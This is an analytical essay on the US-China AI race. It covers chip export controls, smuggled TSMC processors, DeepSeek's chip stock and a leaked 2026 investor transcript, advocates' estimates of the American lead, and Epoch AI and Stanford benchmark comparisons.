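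Huawei designed the Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI chip, and in early 2024 observers usually assumed that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made it. SMIC's output depended on how many wafers it could process and on its yield, the share of chips that work. If a wafer has room for 80 large chips, a yield of 50 per cent gives 40 working chips and a yield of 20 per cent gives 16, at the same cost. SMIC published no yield figure, but in November 2024 unnamed sources told Reuters that the yield for the 910B's successor, the 910C, was around 20 per cent.

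In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took a 910B apart and found that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made the processor inside. TSMC was not allowed to make such chips for Huawei, which had apparently ordered them through another company. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors, according to government officials. The 910B had looked like evidence of what Chinese factories could do, but it was partly evidence that chips were getting past the export controls.

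At a conference in Macau in May 2024, Xu Bing, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said the company had bought about 45,000 Nvidia chips and was one of the largest buyers in Chinese history. Geopolitechs published a translation of the discussion in *Chinese AI entrepreneurs in conversation* (2024). Xu didn't break the number down by model or year, so it can't be used to estimate SenseTime's computing power, because a chip from 2018 does a small fraction of the work of an H800.

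### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

In 2024 people usually said DeepSeek had the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought. In November, the ChinaTalk translators of Liang's interview contrasted this with a guess by Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had more than "50k Hopper GPUs". Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. The translators said that many Hopper chips would provide "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the A100s.

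It was less than that. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so even 50,000 H100s would have had only fifteen times the power of 10,000 A100s, which is a little over one order of magnitude. The breakdown that Patel and colleagues published on 31 January 2025 brings the figure down further. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. If H20s made up the whole remainder, the stock looks like this:

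| Chip | Number | Equivalent in H100s, by score |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 |

The 50,000 Hopper chips had about half the arithmetic power of 50,000 H100s, and some may still have been on order. Patel and colleagues warned that people were mistaking the Hopper chips for H100s. DeepSeek, which shared the chips with High-Flyer, kept them in several places, so it could not have used them all for one training run.

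Even so, the count of 10,000 A100s was clearly incomplete, since DeepSeek's own papers describe work on H800s. The estimate of 50,000 chips included 10,000 H100s. The H100 was only just coming onto the market when the first rule barred it, so a Chinese company with that many had probably broken the rules to buy them or was using them outside China. Amodei, who accepted the total of 50,000, thought it very likely that smugglers had supplied some of DeepSeek's chips. Neither he nor SemiAnalysis published evidence of a particular shipment.

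The size of DeepSeek's chip stock affects how impressive the research behind V3 was, but not how much computing power V3's final training took, since that run used 2,048 H800s, only a fifth of the H800s in the estimate. With 25,000 H100-equivalents, DeepSeek could have tried many ideas at once and kept the best, but with a few thousand it would have had to choose much more carefully.

### Aschenbrenner's price comparison

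Aschenbrenner expected export controls to do much less than others hoped. He called them a "huge deal" and very far-sighted when the government introduced them, but he disagreed that they had put China out of the race. His argument in *Situational Awareness* compares the price and performance of chips. He estimated that the 910B cost about 120,000 yuan ($17,000) and performed roughly as well as an A100, while the H100 cost $20,000 to $25,000 and had about three times that performance.

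To buy the performance of one H100, a Chinese company needed three 910Bs, which cost $51,000. Dividing this by the price of the H100 gives

$51,000 / $25,000 ≈ 2.0 and $51,000 / $20,000 ≈ 2.6

so China paid between 2 and 2.6 times as much for the same performance. Aschenbrenner rounded this to "2-3x".

He didn't think this would stop a determined government. By his figures, chips are only 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. At 55 per cent, a 2.6-fold rise in the cost of chips would make the whole data centre about 1.9 times as expensive. Most of the price of an Nvidia chip is also profit. By his estimate, manufacturing the chip, with its memory and packaging, costs less than 20 per cent of the price, or under $5,000 for an H100. A Chinese manufacturer with three times Nvidia's costs could therefore sell the same performance for $15,000 and still undercut Nvidia. He thought China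 could cope even if its chips were ten times as expensive.

The figure of 1.9 is somewhat too low, because three chips take up more space than one and need more electricity and cables. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this but considered it a hassle rather than an obstacle. He expected electricity to be the real limit on the largest clusters, and China had the advantage there because it had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the entire United States had.

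The arithmetic is correct. A cluster with the power of 100,000 H100s would take 300,000 910Bs, which would cost $5.1 billion. ByteDance or Tencent could have afforded that in 2024, but it isn't clear that anyone could have supplied the chips. Aschenbrenner left open how many China could make, though he saw "at least a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years, partly because China could import its ordinary chips and use all its most advanced factories for AI.

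Sales of Nvidia's H20 suggest that Huawei could not deliver its 910B in large numbers. Aschenbrenner judged the 910B about as good as an A100, which has twice the H20's performance score, yet Chinese companies bought the H20 in huge numbers. Some wanted its memory, and many had software written for Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia would have had more trouble selling a million H20s if Huawei had been able to deliver a million 910Bs.

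In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That many 910Bs would have equalled about 67,000 H100s. The 910C combines two of the 910B's processors, so 200,000 of those would have equalled roughly 130,000 H100s. Even if every chip were a 910C, Huawei's annual output would have had a lower total score than the H20s that Nvidia produced in nine months. Kessler was defending his own policy, so he had a motive to make Huawei's output look small. If he was roughly right, the large-scale production that Aschenbrenner thought possible had not happened a year after he wrote, although he had allowed "a few years".

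### Holding back, leaking, or backfiring

In 2024, some observers thought the chip export controls were holding China back, while others thought restricted chips were still getting through. A third group believed the controls were backfiring by forcing Chinese companies to become efficient and to buy Chinese chips.

The best evidence that export controls were holding China back came from Chinese executives. In July Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips. According to Geopolitechs, Xu said at the conference in Macau, shortly before *Situational Awareness* came out, that computing power was the biggest difference between China and the United States, with a roughly tenfold gap. Zhang Wen, the founder of the chip designer Biren, also expected computing power to hold back China's large models in the short and medium term. The United States had imposed sanctions on SenseTime,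 where he used to work, and then on Biren.

Xu's tenfold gap is less precise than it sounds. He mentioned it once about the two countries and again right after giving SenseTime's own purchases, and he named no source. He was optimistic that investment could close the gap, arguing that computing power was a commodity that investors could finance with borrowed money, much as they finance real estate. SenseTime rents out computing power, so he was also promoting his business. His argument assumed that suppliers would be allowed to sell China the chips.

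Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, was on the same panel and was less worried. He acknowledged that the United States had more computing power but expected Chinese models to stay within a year and a half of the best American ones. Like Xu and Zhang, he ran a company under American sanctions. All three had some reason to complain about the controls and some reason to assure customers that their companies could cope, but none denied the shortage.

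There was also strong evidence that the controls were leaking. The Bureau acknowledged this in 2023 when it extended the rules to other countries to prevent diversion. The TSMC processors in Huawei's chips were a larger failure, and the H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek would be another if the estimate was right. The controls could still have had an effect despite the leaks, because a company that buys through smugglers usually pays more and can't count on repairs or on getting another 10,000 chips next year. In January 2025, Amodei argued that the controls had let tens of thousands of chips through, but that enforcing them properly could keep China from getting the millions it would need later.

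One of the two parts of the argument that export controls were backfiring was a claim about efficiency, which rested mostly on DeepSeek. In an interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company studied new model designs because it wanted stronger models from "limited resources". That fits the idea that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, but any start-up has limited resources, so the scarcity need not have come from the export controls.

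In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security answered a comment from a member of Congress, who had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones if American companies couldn't sell theirs. The Bureau replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and had tried to keep the controls narrow. In 2024, China's leading AI companies showed little sign of switching to Chinese chips. DeepSeek had announced partnerships with Huawei, but according to Patel and colleagues it had done very little with Huawei's chips by January 2025. Liang thought many Chinese chips struggled because no community of developers supported them and their makers got their information second-hand.

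These three views are compatible. A ban can cause a shortage even if some chips get through, and a shortage gives companies a reason to invest in substitutes. The disagreement was about what would have happened without the controls. China would have had more Nvidia chips in 2024, probably far more, and Huawei would have had fewer customers. Someone who expected AGI by 2027 would accept a stronger Huawei in 2030 in exchange for fewer chips in China in 2024, but someone who expected AGI in 2040 might not.

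People also judged the controls against different aims. By the middle of 2024, the controls had failed to keep China from building a model as good as GPT-4, but they were succeeding in keeping it from having as many advanced chips as the United States. The Bureau's stated purpose was to slow the Chinese military, which is hard to judge from benchmark scores or chip counts.

### What Liang reportedly told investors in 2026

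By 2025 the gap in computing power between the two countries was easier to see. Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters from May of that year showed that about three-quarters of the computing power it had identified was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, a fivefold gap. The data covered only a small part of the world's chips, and Chinese companies had good reasons to hide their clusters, so the true gap could easily have been closer to Xu's tenfold figure.

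A more detailed account appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of a long meeting between Liang and investors circulated online. The Chinese technology site Huxiu published it, but warned that the text came from a PDF that dated the meeting to 20 May, that software had transcribed and edited it without separating the speakers, and that Huxiu had not heard a recording. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended a new fundraising round within days. The suspension suggests that the company took the leak seriously, but it doesn't prove that the transcript is accurate.

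Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, gives the fullest summary in English, based on minutes that the news service Yicai had seen. Liang attributes every difference between the two countries, including those in talent and model quality, to computing power. According to Huxiu's summary, computing power affects talent because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so learn less. Liang says DeepSeek gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies, but is still 12 to 18 months behind them. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives 6 to 18 months for China as a whole, which shows how much such figures can vary between reports of a leaked text.

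According to the minutes, DeepSeek's own stock was equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. This is hard to reconcile with the January 2025 estimate. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of 24,500 H100s then, it should have had more in May 2026. If most of the 20,000 were new, it had fewer than 10,000 in early 2026. SemiAnalysis may have counted chips that belonged to High-Flyer or that never arrived. Liang may also have left out older chips, or the software may have transcribed a number incorrectly. The transcript is a reason to doubt the higher estimate, but it is too weak a source to settle the dispute.

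Measured against Aschenbrenner's comparison, the minutes are favourable to Huawei on price but unfavourable on volume. They describe Huawei's newest system, the 950 SuperPod, as comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. If that is true, most of Huawei's two- to threefold disadvantage of 2024 has gone. Huawei achieves this by connecting a very large number of weaker chips. According to *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, a report on the transcript in the Spanish newspaper OKdiario, Liang counted four Huawei 950s as equal to one current Nvidia chip but did not specify the kind of work. In 2024 it took three 910Bs to equal an H100, so Huawei had not gained on Nvidia chip for chip.

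The question Aschenbrenner left open in 2024 was still unresolved two years later. Zhang and ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese digest of the transcript, both report Liang as saying that production capacity is the constraint on Chinese chips. He expected to solve most of the software problems within a year. According to OKdiario, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its model 950 chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. The allocation was small for China's best-known AI company, but it was a large increase from the start of 2025, when DeepSeek had done "very little" with Huawei's chips. That increase strengthened the case of those who had warned that the controls would create customers for Huawei.

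Liang had a motive to blame a shortage of computing power, since he was asking investors for money to buy more. But he had also complained about the chip bans in 2024, when he wasn't raising money. Zhipu and MiniMax were short of computing capacity in 2026 too, which was one reason they raised their prices.

The export controls weren't the only cause of the shortage. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but in the minutes he cites both China's lower investment in AI and the restrictions on chips as causes. He estimates that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, roughly ten times as many as the best Chinese ones. According to OKdiario, training one would take about 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and Liang told the investors that it couldn't afford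 such a model even if it spent all the new money on computing power. If he was right, DeepSeek could not have matched the largest American models in 2026 even if Washington had let it buy any chip it wanted.

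## What advocates of a race said about the size of the American lead

Race advocates' estimates of the American lead ranged from three years to almost nothing, and several claimed a lead without saying how long it was. Few used the test scores, training costs, prices and chip estimates that were available in 2024 for judging how far behind China was.

The table lists what the advocates said, with the estimates of two Chinese executives for comparison. A dash means the speaker said nothing on that column's subject in the speech or passage in question.

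| Date (2024) | Speaker | Words | Gap asserted | Evidence cited | Policy drawn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | paraphrase only | at least 2 years | – | – |
| May | Eric Schmidt | "well ahead two or three years probably" | 2 to 3 years | China's shortage of chips | no premature regulation |
| 4 June | Leopold Aschenbrenner | "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs" | over a year at GPT-4's level | Yi-Large on Chatbot Arena; Yi-34B's design | secure the AI companies, build data centres in America |
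| About June | Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI | "basically carbon copies of American models" | no figure | – | secure the companies; spend on chips, power and data |
| 25 July | Sam Altman | "currently has a lead in AI development" | no figure | – | security, infrastructure, export rules, global norms |
| September | Kai-Fu Lee | paraphrase only | 6 to 9 months | – | – |
| October | Dario Amodei | "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" | no figure | – | scale quickly, block rivals' access to chips |
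| 16 October | Kai-Fu Lee | "only 5 months behind OpenAI's model" | 5 months | Yi-Lightning on Chatbot Arena | – |
| November | Eric Schmidt | "caught up or they're very close behind" | little or none | Qwen and a Tencent model | – |
| 19 November | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | "neck and neck" | none overall, across many technologies | – | a government programme to acquire AGI |

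### Eric Schmidt changes his mind

Schmidt had spent about ten years urging the American security establishment to take AI more seriously, and had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He spoke to TIME before the 2024 elections, just after returning from his first trip to China in three years. He judged that the Chinese were two to three years behind and would catch up "if we stop running".

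Schmidt gave almost the same figure at a conference in Washington in May 2024. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, a transcript of a Bloomberg recording, quotes him calling the lead "an eternity" in his world and saying he expected it to last for a while. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reports the same words, and adds that he considered the shortage of chips China's biggest obstacle. He concluded that America was "the likely winner if we don't screw it up", and gave regulating too early, as he thought Europe had, as an example of screwing it up. He expected some regulation within ten years, but thought the companies' voluntary safety commitments were enough for now.

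In November Schmidt told Bloomberg that he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind. He said a meeting had convinced him of that figure, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. The meeting may have taken place on the trip he described to TIME, in which case the figure was already old when he repeated it in May. He said that in the last couple of weeks China had released models that rivalled the best American ones, "which I never thought would be possible". He named Qwen and a model that the transcript calls "Hongyong", which is almost certainly Tencent's Hunyuan, since Tencent released Hunyuan-Large that month.

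These two models were weak evidence for such a large revision. Tencent had compared Hunyuan-Large mainly with Meta's best open model, and Qwen2.5 was nearly nine points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in science. If China was two and a half years behind in May and level in November, its companies had covered in six months what took American companies three years. It is more likely that the estimate in May was too high.

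Some people understood Schmidt to have said that month that China was ahead. The Harvard Crimson, reporting on a forum at Harvard on 18 November, wrote that Schmidt "said the U.S. is falling behind China", and later referred to China's "newfound lead". Both phrases are the reporters' own, and in the sentences they quote, Schmidt never says that China is ahead. He says that American restrictions on hardware "worked for a while" and that the Chinese "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". He also says "we screwed up in this area", which could mean either that America had lost its lead or that it had let China catch up. He may have gone further in a sentence the reporters didn't quote, but the Bloomberg recording is better evidence of his view, and in it he describes China as level or slightly behind.

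### Aschenbrenner: a clear lead that China could erase

Aschenbrenner supported his estimate better than Schmidt did, because he named a model, a test and a date. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he wrote that Yi-Large "seems to be a GPT-4-class model" on Chatbot Arena, but came out over a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and Yi-Large in May 2024, so the lag was fourteen months, as judged by Arena users.

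His other evidence was weaker. He called Chinese models "often mere ripoffs" of American open releases and gave Yi-34B as his example, though nearly all developers share architectures. He also said that Qwen's code cited Mistral a lot and took this as a sign that China depended on American open-source models, but Mistral is a French company.

But he called the present gap "merely a prelude". He thought that once the Chinese government took AGI seriously, it could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

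The argument about building rested on China's advantage in electricity. He expected the largest future data centres to need 100 gigawatts, and environmental reviews and permits could delay a power project in the United States for a decade.

Building alone would not be enough, because he credited improved methods with at least half of all progress in AI. Theft was therefore central to his argument, and he considered it trivially easy given the companies' security.

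Some people objected that stolen methods would be of little use without tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing a job and can't easily write down. Aschenbrenner agreed that large training runs take tacit skill, but argued that Chinese companies already had it because they had trained large models. He thought they lacked the recipe, such as the right architecture and the right balance of model size and data, which someone could pass on in "a one-hour call". He added that China might even skip this step and steal the weights of a finished AGI. It could then set many copies of the model to work on AI research, with less caution than the Americans.

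He gave the companies little time. Without much tighter security, he expected them to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

This argument overlooks another way for China to get good methods, which is to invent them. Aschenbrenner wrote that China didn't seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years, but DeepSeek had published V2, with its new form of attention, four weeks earlier. If Chinese researchers could develop the methods themselves, tightening security at American companies would protect less of the lead than he hoped. His answer about tacit knowledge makes this more likely, since teams that are good at large training runs are also the ones that can test new ideas.

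Aschenbrenner admitted that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to its own power and stifle it with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it".

### Altman, Wang, Amodei and the commission

In his July newspaper article, Altman claimed an American lead but did not say how large it was. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes him as writing that continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous amounts to catch up and overtake. He mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the race would rule the world. These are evidence of what governments wanted but don't show how good their models were.

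Altman told Axios that he wasn't seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington. After the presidential election he wrote that it was "critically important" for the United States to maintain its lead, and he told Fox Business that it needed the best AI infrastructure in the world, according to Fortune (2024). He still didn't say how large the lead was. OpenAI needed the data centres and power plants that he wanted the government to help build. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also says his article had an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

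Wang's company, Scale AI, produces training data for AI developers and the American military. In ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, an interview from about June 2024, he said that American leadership was the default because the best Chinese models were copies. The interviewer later remarked that Chinese models were "basically as good as the American ones" on Chatbot Arena and a Chinese leaderboard, and that the government should invest in understanding this. Wang replied, "We're of one mind on this." He may have agreed only that the government was paying too little attention. If he also agreed about the models, he thought they were copies about as good as the originals, which is possible but leaves it unclear what the American lead consisted of.

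By his figures, Huawei was making about 100,000 AI chips a quarter and Nvidia about a million. He thought the United States should be concerned once the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's fell to three to one. None of the other advocates said in advance what measurement would change their assessment.

Amodei gives no estimate either when he sets out his "entente strategy". He writes that the coalition of democracies "seeks to gain" a clear advantage, which leaves open whether he thought it already had one. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his reason for wanting this advantage, that democracies must "be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI comes into the world. Anthropic stood to benefit from his proposals, because the chip restrictions he favoured would hold back its Chinese competitors.

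The commission's "neck and neck" compares the two countries across technologies, not in AI alone. In the full sentence, which The Decoder quotes, the commission says that the leader varies by technology. That would be true if America led in AI and China in batteries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, argues for hurrying on the grounds that whoever secures a lead in technologies with "first mover advantages" will tip the balance of power.

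MeriTalk counted 32 recommendations in the report, with the AGI programme at the top. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. But the report offers no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, and it mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages recommending the American one. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the American programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He justified the programme by saying that AGI was where "everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be first.

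### Chinese executives gave shorter and longer gaps

Tsai's estimate is close to Schmidt's from the same months, but the source for it here is second-hand. *A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference* (Shao, 2024) refers to Tsai's "candid admission" that China was at least two years behind in generative AI. As chairman of Alibaba, which sells AI models, Tsai had little to gain from saying this. He said it before Alibaba released Qwen2 in June.

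Shao, who advises technology companies on expanding abroad, agreed with Tsai after visiting the conference in July. There she saw chatbots that needed prompts in English and an image program that drew a baby with bright fuchsia skin. The products on display were little evidence of how good the best Chinese language models were. She also believed that Chinese developers could train only on text from inside China's censored internet, but 01.AI, at least, had trained Yi on English as well as Chinese text.

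Lee gave a much smaller gap in September. NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months* reports that he put the top Chinese companies six to nine months behind and the weaker ones about fifteen. He was speaking at a forum for private equity investors, and he ran a venture capital firm and an AI start-up, so he had reason to make Chinese AI look like a good investment. About five weeks later, at the launch of Yi-Lightning, he told TMTPost that his own company was only five months behind OpenAI. In September he was describing the leading Chinese companies in general, while in October he was comparing one model with the first version of GPT-4o, so the smaller number doesn't mean that China had gained on America in those weeks.

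The interviewer from TMTPost said that Yi-Large had cut the gap to six months in May. Aschenbrenner, looking at the same model on the same leaderboard, put it more than a year behind. Aschenbrenner probably counted from the original GPT-4 of March 2023, while the interviewer counted from GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Counting from the older version more than doubles the gap.

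Chinese executives disagreed with one another roughly as much as the Americans did, if Liu Qingfeng's limit of a year and a half is included. But they gave a number more often, perhaps because investors and customers asked them for one.

### Where the gap was heading

Several speakers had a clearer view of where the gap was heading than of its present size.

| Speaker | Expected course of the gap | Reason |
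|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, May | America stays well ahead for a while | China lacks chips |
| Aschenbrenner, June | comfortable American lead if secrets are safe, none if they aren't | theft, and China's speed in building |
| Wang, about June | America leads by default, but loses without better security | theft, electricity, data |
| Shao, July | America keeps its lead | China lacks chips and data |
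| Altman, July | uncertain | authoritarian governments will spend heavily |
| Lee, October | stays at about six months at best | American companies have far more chips |

Lee had just given the smallest estimate of the gap that anyone offered before Schmidt changed his mind, but he didn't predict that it would shrink further. He told TMTPost that others were training on 100,000 chips, while 01.AI had 2,000. Keeping the gap at about six months would be a good result, he said, and closing it would probably take an unprecedented algorithm. Some of his friends abroad had feared that China would fall three, five or even ten years behind. In the same conversation, he said that chips would "not be a problem" for China's leading start-ups. He may have meant that they had enough chips to train a good model, but not enough to overtake OpenAI.

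Among the American advocates, Aschenbrenner and Wang expected China to catch up through theft and construction, while Altman expected it to do so through spending. Only Schmidt, in November, said he had been surprised by how good the Chinese models were, though he credited state subsidies and China's larger supply of electricity.

### Did the policy depend on the estimate?

Wang's estimate of the American lead changed over two years. In 2023 he told government officials, "We're risking America falling behind," according to Bloomberg (2023). He pointed out that the Chinese military had invested at least $1.6 billion in AI in 2020, while the Pentagon had invested about $1.3 billion. In a statement to the Senate, also in 2023, he called AI "China's Apollo Project". He later said that Chinese models were more than a year behind at the time.

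On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Wang wrote in an open letter to President Trump on Scale AI's website that this was "no longer the case". Two days later he told CNBC (2025) that DeepSeek's model was "roughly on par with the best American models". In testimony to Congress that April, Wang (2025) described a "neck-and-neck race" in which China led on data, America led on compute, and the two were tied on algorithms.

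Wang wanted the government to do more about data throughout this period. In 2023 he urged the military to turn what its sensors and satellites collected into training data. In 2024 he proposed a national data repository to which scientists would contribute their expertise. In the letter of January 2025 he complained that the government spent about 90 per cent of its AI money on algorithms and neglected chips and data. His company, Scale AI, was in the data business. He may have founded it because he believed that data mattered, but his advice about data didn't depend on the size of the American lead.

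His advice on security did change. In the ChinaTalk interview he said that with such poorly protected companies there was "no way that the United States will win". None of the five steps in his letter seven months later concerns the companies' security. He gave no reason for the change, though he could have argued that China now had less to gain from stealing.

Schmidt urged Americans to keep racing both when he thought they were two or three years ahead and when he thought China had caught up. In May he called the lead an eternity but said the country could still lose it by regulating. In November he said at Harvard that "even small differences, like a few months" could decide the outcome, and in December he co-signed the paper on "democratic advantage". The evidence did change his mind about one policy, chip restrictions, which he no longer believed were holding China back.

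Aschenbrenner's proposals depended more on the American lead. Better security is worthwhile only if American companies know something that China doesn't, and a country can slow down for safety only if it is ahead. If he had thought that China was level with America through its own research, he would have had to drop or rewrite both arguments. He would probably still have wanted the data centres and closer work with the military.

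Altman's position is consistent with a lead of any length, because any lead could shrink. Kuiken's position, that the United States should want to be first, applies whether the country is ahead, level or behind.

Advocates who agreed on the size of the lead could still draw opposite conclusions from it. Schmidt thought caution might waste a lead of two or three years, while Aschenbrenner thought a two-year lead would leave time for caution. Their conclusions differed because they disagreed about whether the greater danger was a Chinese victory or a superintelligence that nobody could control.

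### "What matters is the trend and the stakes"

The advocates had a good reply to this. They argued that the race would end years later, so the present gap was only a starting position, and China could change it quickly by mobilising or stealing. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, even a small reduction in the chance of losing was worth a great deal. Anthropic made the case about stakes again in a later statement on AI leadership, writing that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI might remove that need.

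A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose that a government programme would add six months to the American lead, and that unforeseen events will shift the lead before the finish by a random amount with standard deviation s. If L is the lead in months, then

chance of finishing first = Φ(L / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares Schmidt's two positions, a lead of about 30 months and no lead.

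| Lead before the programme | Chance of winning, s = 12 months | Chance of winning, s = 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 99.4% → 99.9% | 80% → 84% |
| 0 months | 50% → 69% | 50% → 57% |

If the race is fairly predictable, the size of America's lead matters a lot, because the programme adds 19 percentage points when the two countries are level but only half a point when America is 30 months ahead. If leads are fragile, the programme adds about seven points when the countries are level and about four when America is 30 months ahead, so an advocate can reasonably support it without knowing the size of the lead well.

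The reply therefore depends on evidence that leads are fragile, and the advocates had some. Wang described a Google engineer who copied secret designs into a notes app, turned them into PDF files and took them out of the company. Aschenbrenner cited Google's recovery after ChatGPT appeared. But Google already had the chips, the money and many of the researchers, so its recovery is an optimistic guide to how well a country under export controls could catch up.

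High stakes can also be a reason not to race. Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars*, his answer to Amodei, that nobody knew how to control a system much smarter than people. The two approaches are to prove mathematically that the system will stay within its limits, or to give it goals that match humanity's and make sure it keeps them as it improves itself. He thought much of the work called "alignment" aimed only to control what language models say. If he was right, finishing first would be of no use to the winner. In the version carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), he said that in an AGI race between America and China, "the only winners will be machines". He proposed that countries build AI as a tool instead.

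Aschenbrenner acknowledged that a narrow victory could be pyrrhic, but he considered a long American lead the best protection against that. He thought a treaty was unrealistic because an arms agreement is stable only if cheating gains little. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret ones would have made no difference. In AI, a country that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. He expected the United States to offer China a deal only after it was clear that America would win.

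The remaining objection is that advocates who say China will eventually mobilise assume it will do so whatever America does. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to an essay that Amodei published in 2026, accuses him of making the danger he fears more likely by emphasising hostility towards China over cooperation. Aschenbrenner expected rapid progress and trillion-dollar investments to spur China's government into action anyway, in which case America would gain little by holding back. But if the objection is right, an American crash programme could persuade China to start its own.

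## How the claims compare with later measurements

In 2024 nobody could know how long Chinese companies would take to match that year's American models. By the end of 2025 they had matched nearly all of those models, so the claims could be checked against the actual dates.

### Epoch AI's average of seven months

Epoch AI's calculation is the most thorough. It measures time since overtaken from ECI scores, counting scores within one point as equal. It includes only models that set a national record when they came out. It leaves out each country's first such model because the data begin in January 2023 and better models probably existed already.

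By this method, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, and every model that led the world in that time was American.

### DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4

The 14-month maximum comes from May 2024, when Epoch says a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The only model in Epoch's table that fits is DeepSeek-V2, which it dates to 7 May, a day after DeepSeek's own launch date. V2 scores 125.54 and GPT-4 scores 125.76, so V2 counts as matching GPT-4 only under the one-point rule. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so the lag was almost 14 months.

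The first American model in the table to beat V2 by more than a point is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scores 126.57 and came out on 29 February 2024. On 7 May, American models had therefore been past the level of the best Chinese model for 68 days, or a little over two months. A day earlier, when the best Chinese model in the table was still Yi-34B, the gap was almost 14 months.

Both results depend on tiny differences in score:

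| Assumption | Catch-up lag at GPT-4's level | Time since overtaken on 7 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's one-point rule | 14 months | 2.2 months |
| No one-point rule | 18 months | 14 months |
| Claude 3 Opus scores 0.04 points less | 14 months | 0.9 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 was clearly better than V2 | 14 months | 6 months |

Without the one-point rule, V2 is still behind GPT-4. The first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 is then Qwen2.5-72B, in September 2024. The last row matters because Epoch has no score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which Chatbot Arena users rated highly in 2023.

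The scores are much less certain than these differences. Epoch's interval for V2 runs from 118.2 to 128.3. The lower end would make V2 worse than Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, and the upper end would make it about as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released six days after V2. The interval for GPT-4 is even wider.

A one-point error also corresponded to more months of progress in early 2024 than it did later. The best American score rose by only 2.7 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or about one point every five months. From September 2024 to November 2025 it rose by 17.6 points, or more than one point a month.

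Epoch AI also revises its scores. An earlier edition scored DeepSeek-V3 at 132.3, behind o1-preview. The newer edition gives the original V3 and its improved March 2025 version a joint score of 136.5, ahead of o1-preview.

Epoch's published range doesn't quite fit its own rule. With the release dates in the table, the rule gives 2.2 months for V2 and about one month for R1, both below the reported minimum of four. Counting from the release of the American model that each had matched gives 14 months for V2 and a little over four for R1, which are the two ends of Epoch's range. Epoch may therefore have measured something closer to a catch-up lag, and its seven-month figure is best compared with claims about catch-up time.

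### How the scores converged during 2024

Stanford's 2025 AI Index compared the best American and Chinese scores. MMMU, in the second row, has university-level questions that include images.

| Test | American lead at the end of 2023 (percentage points) | At the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 |

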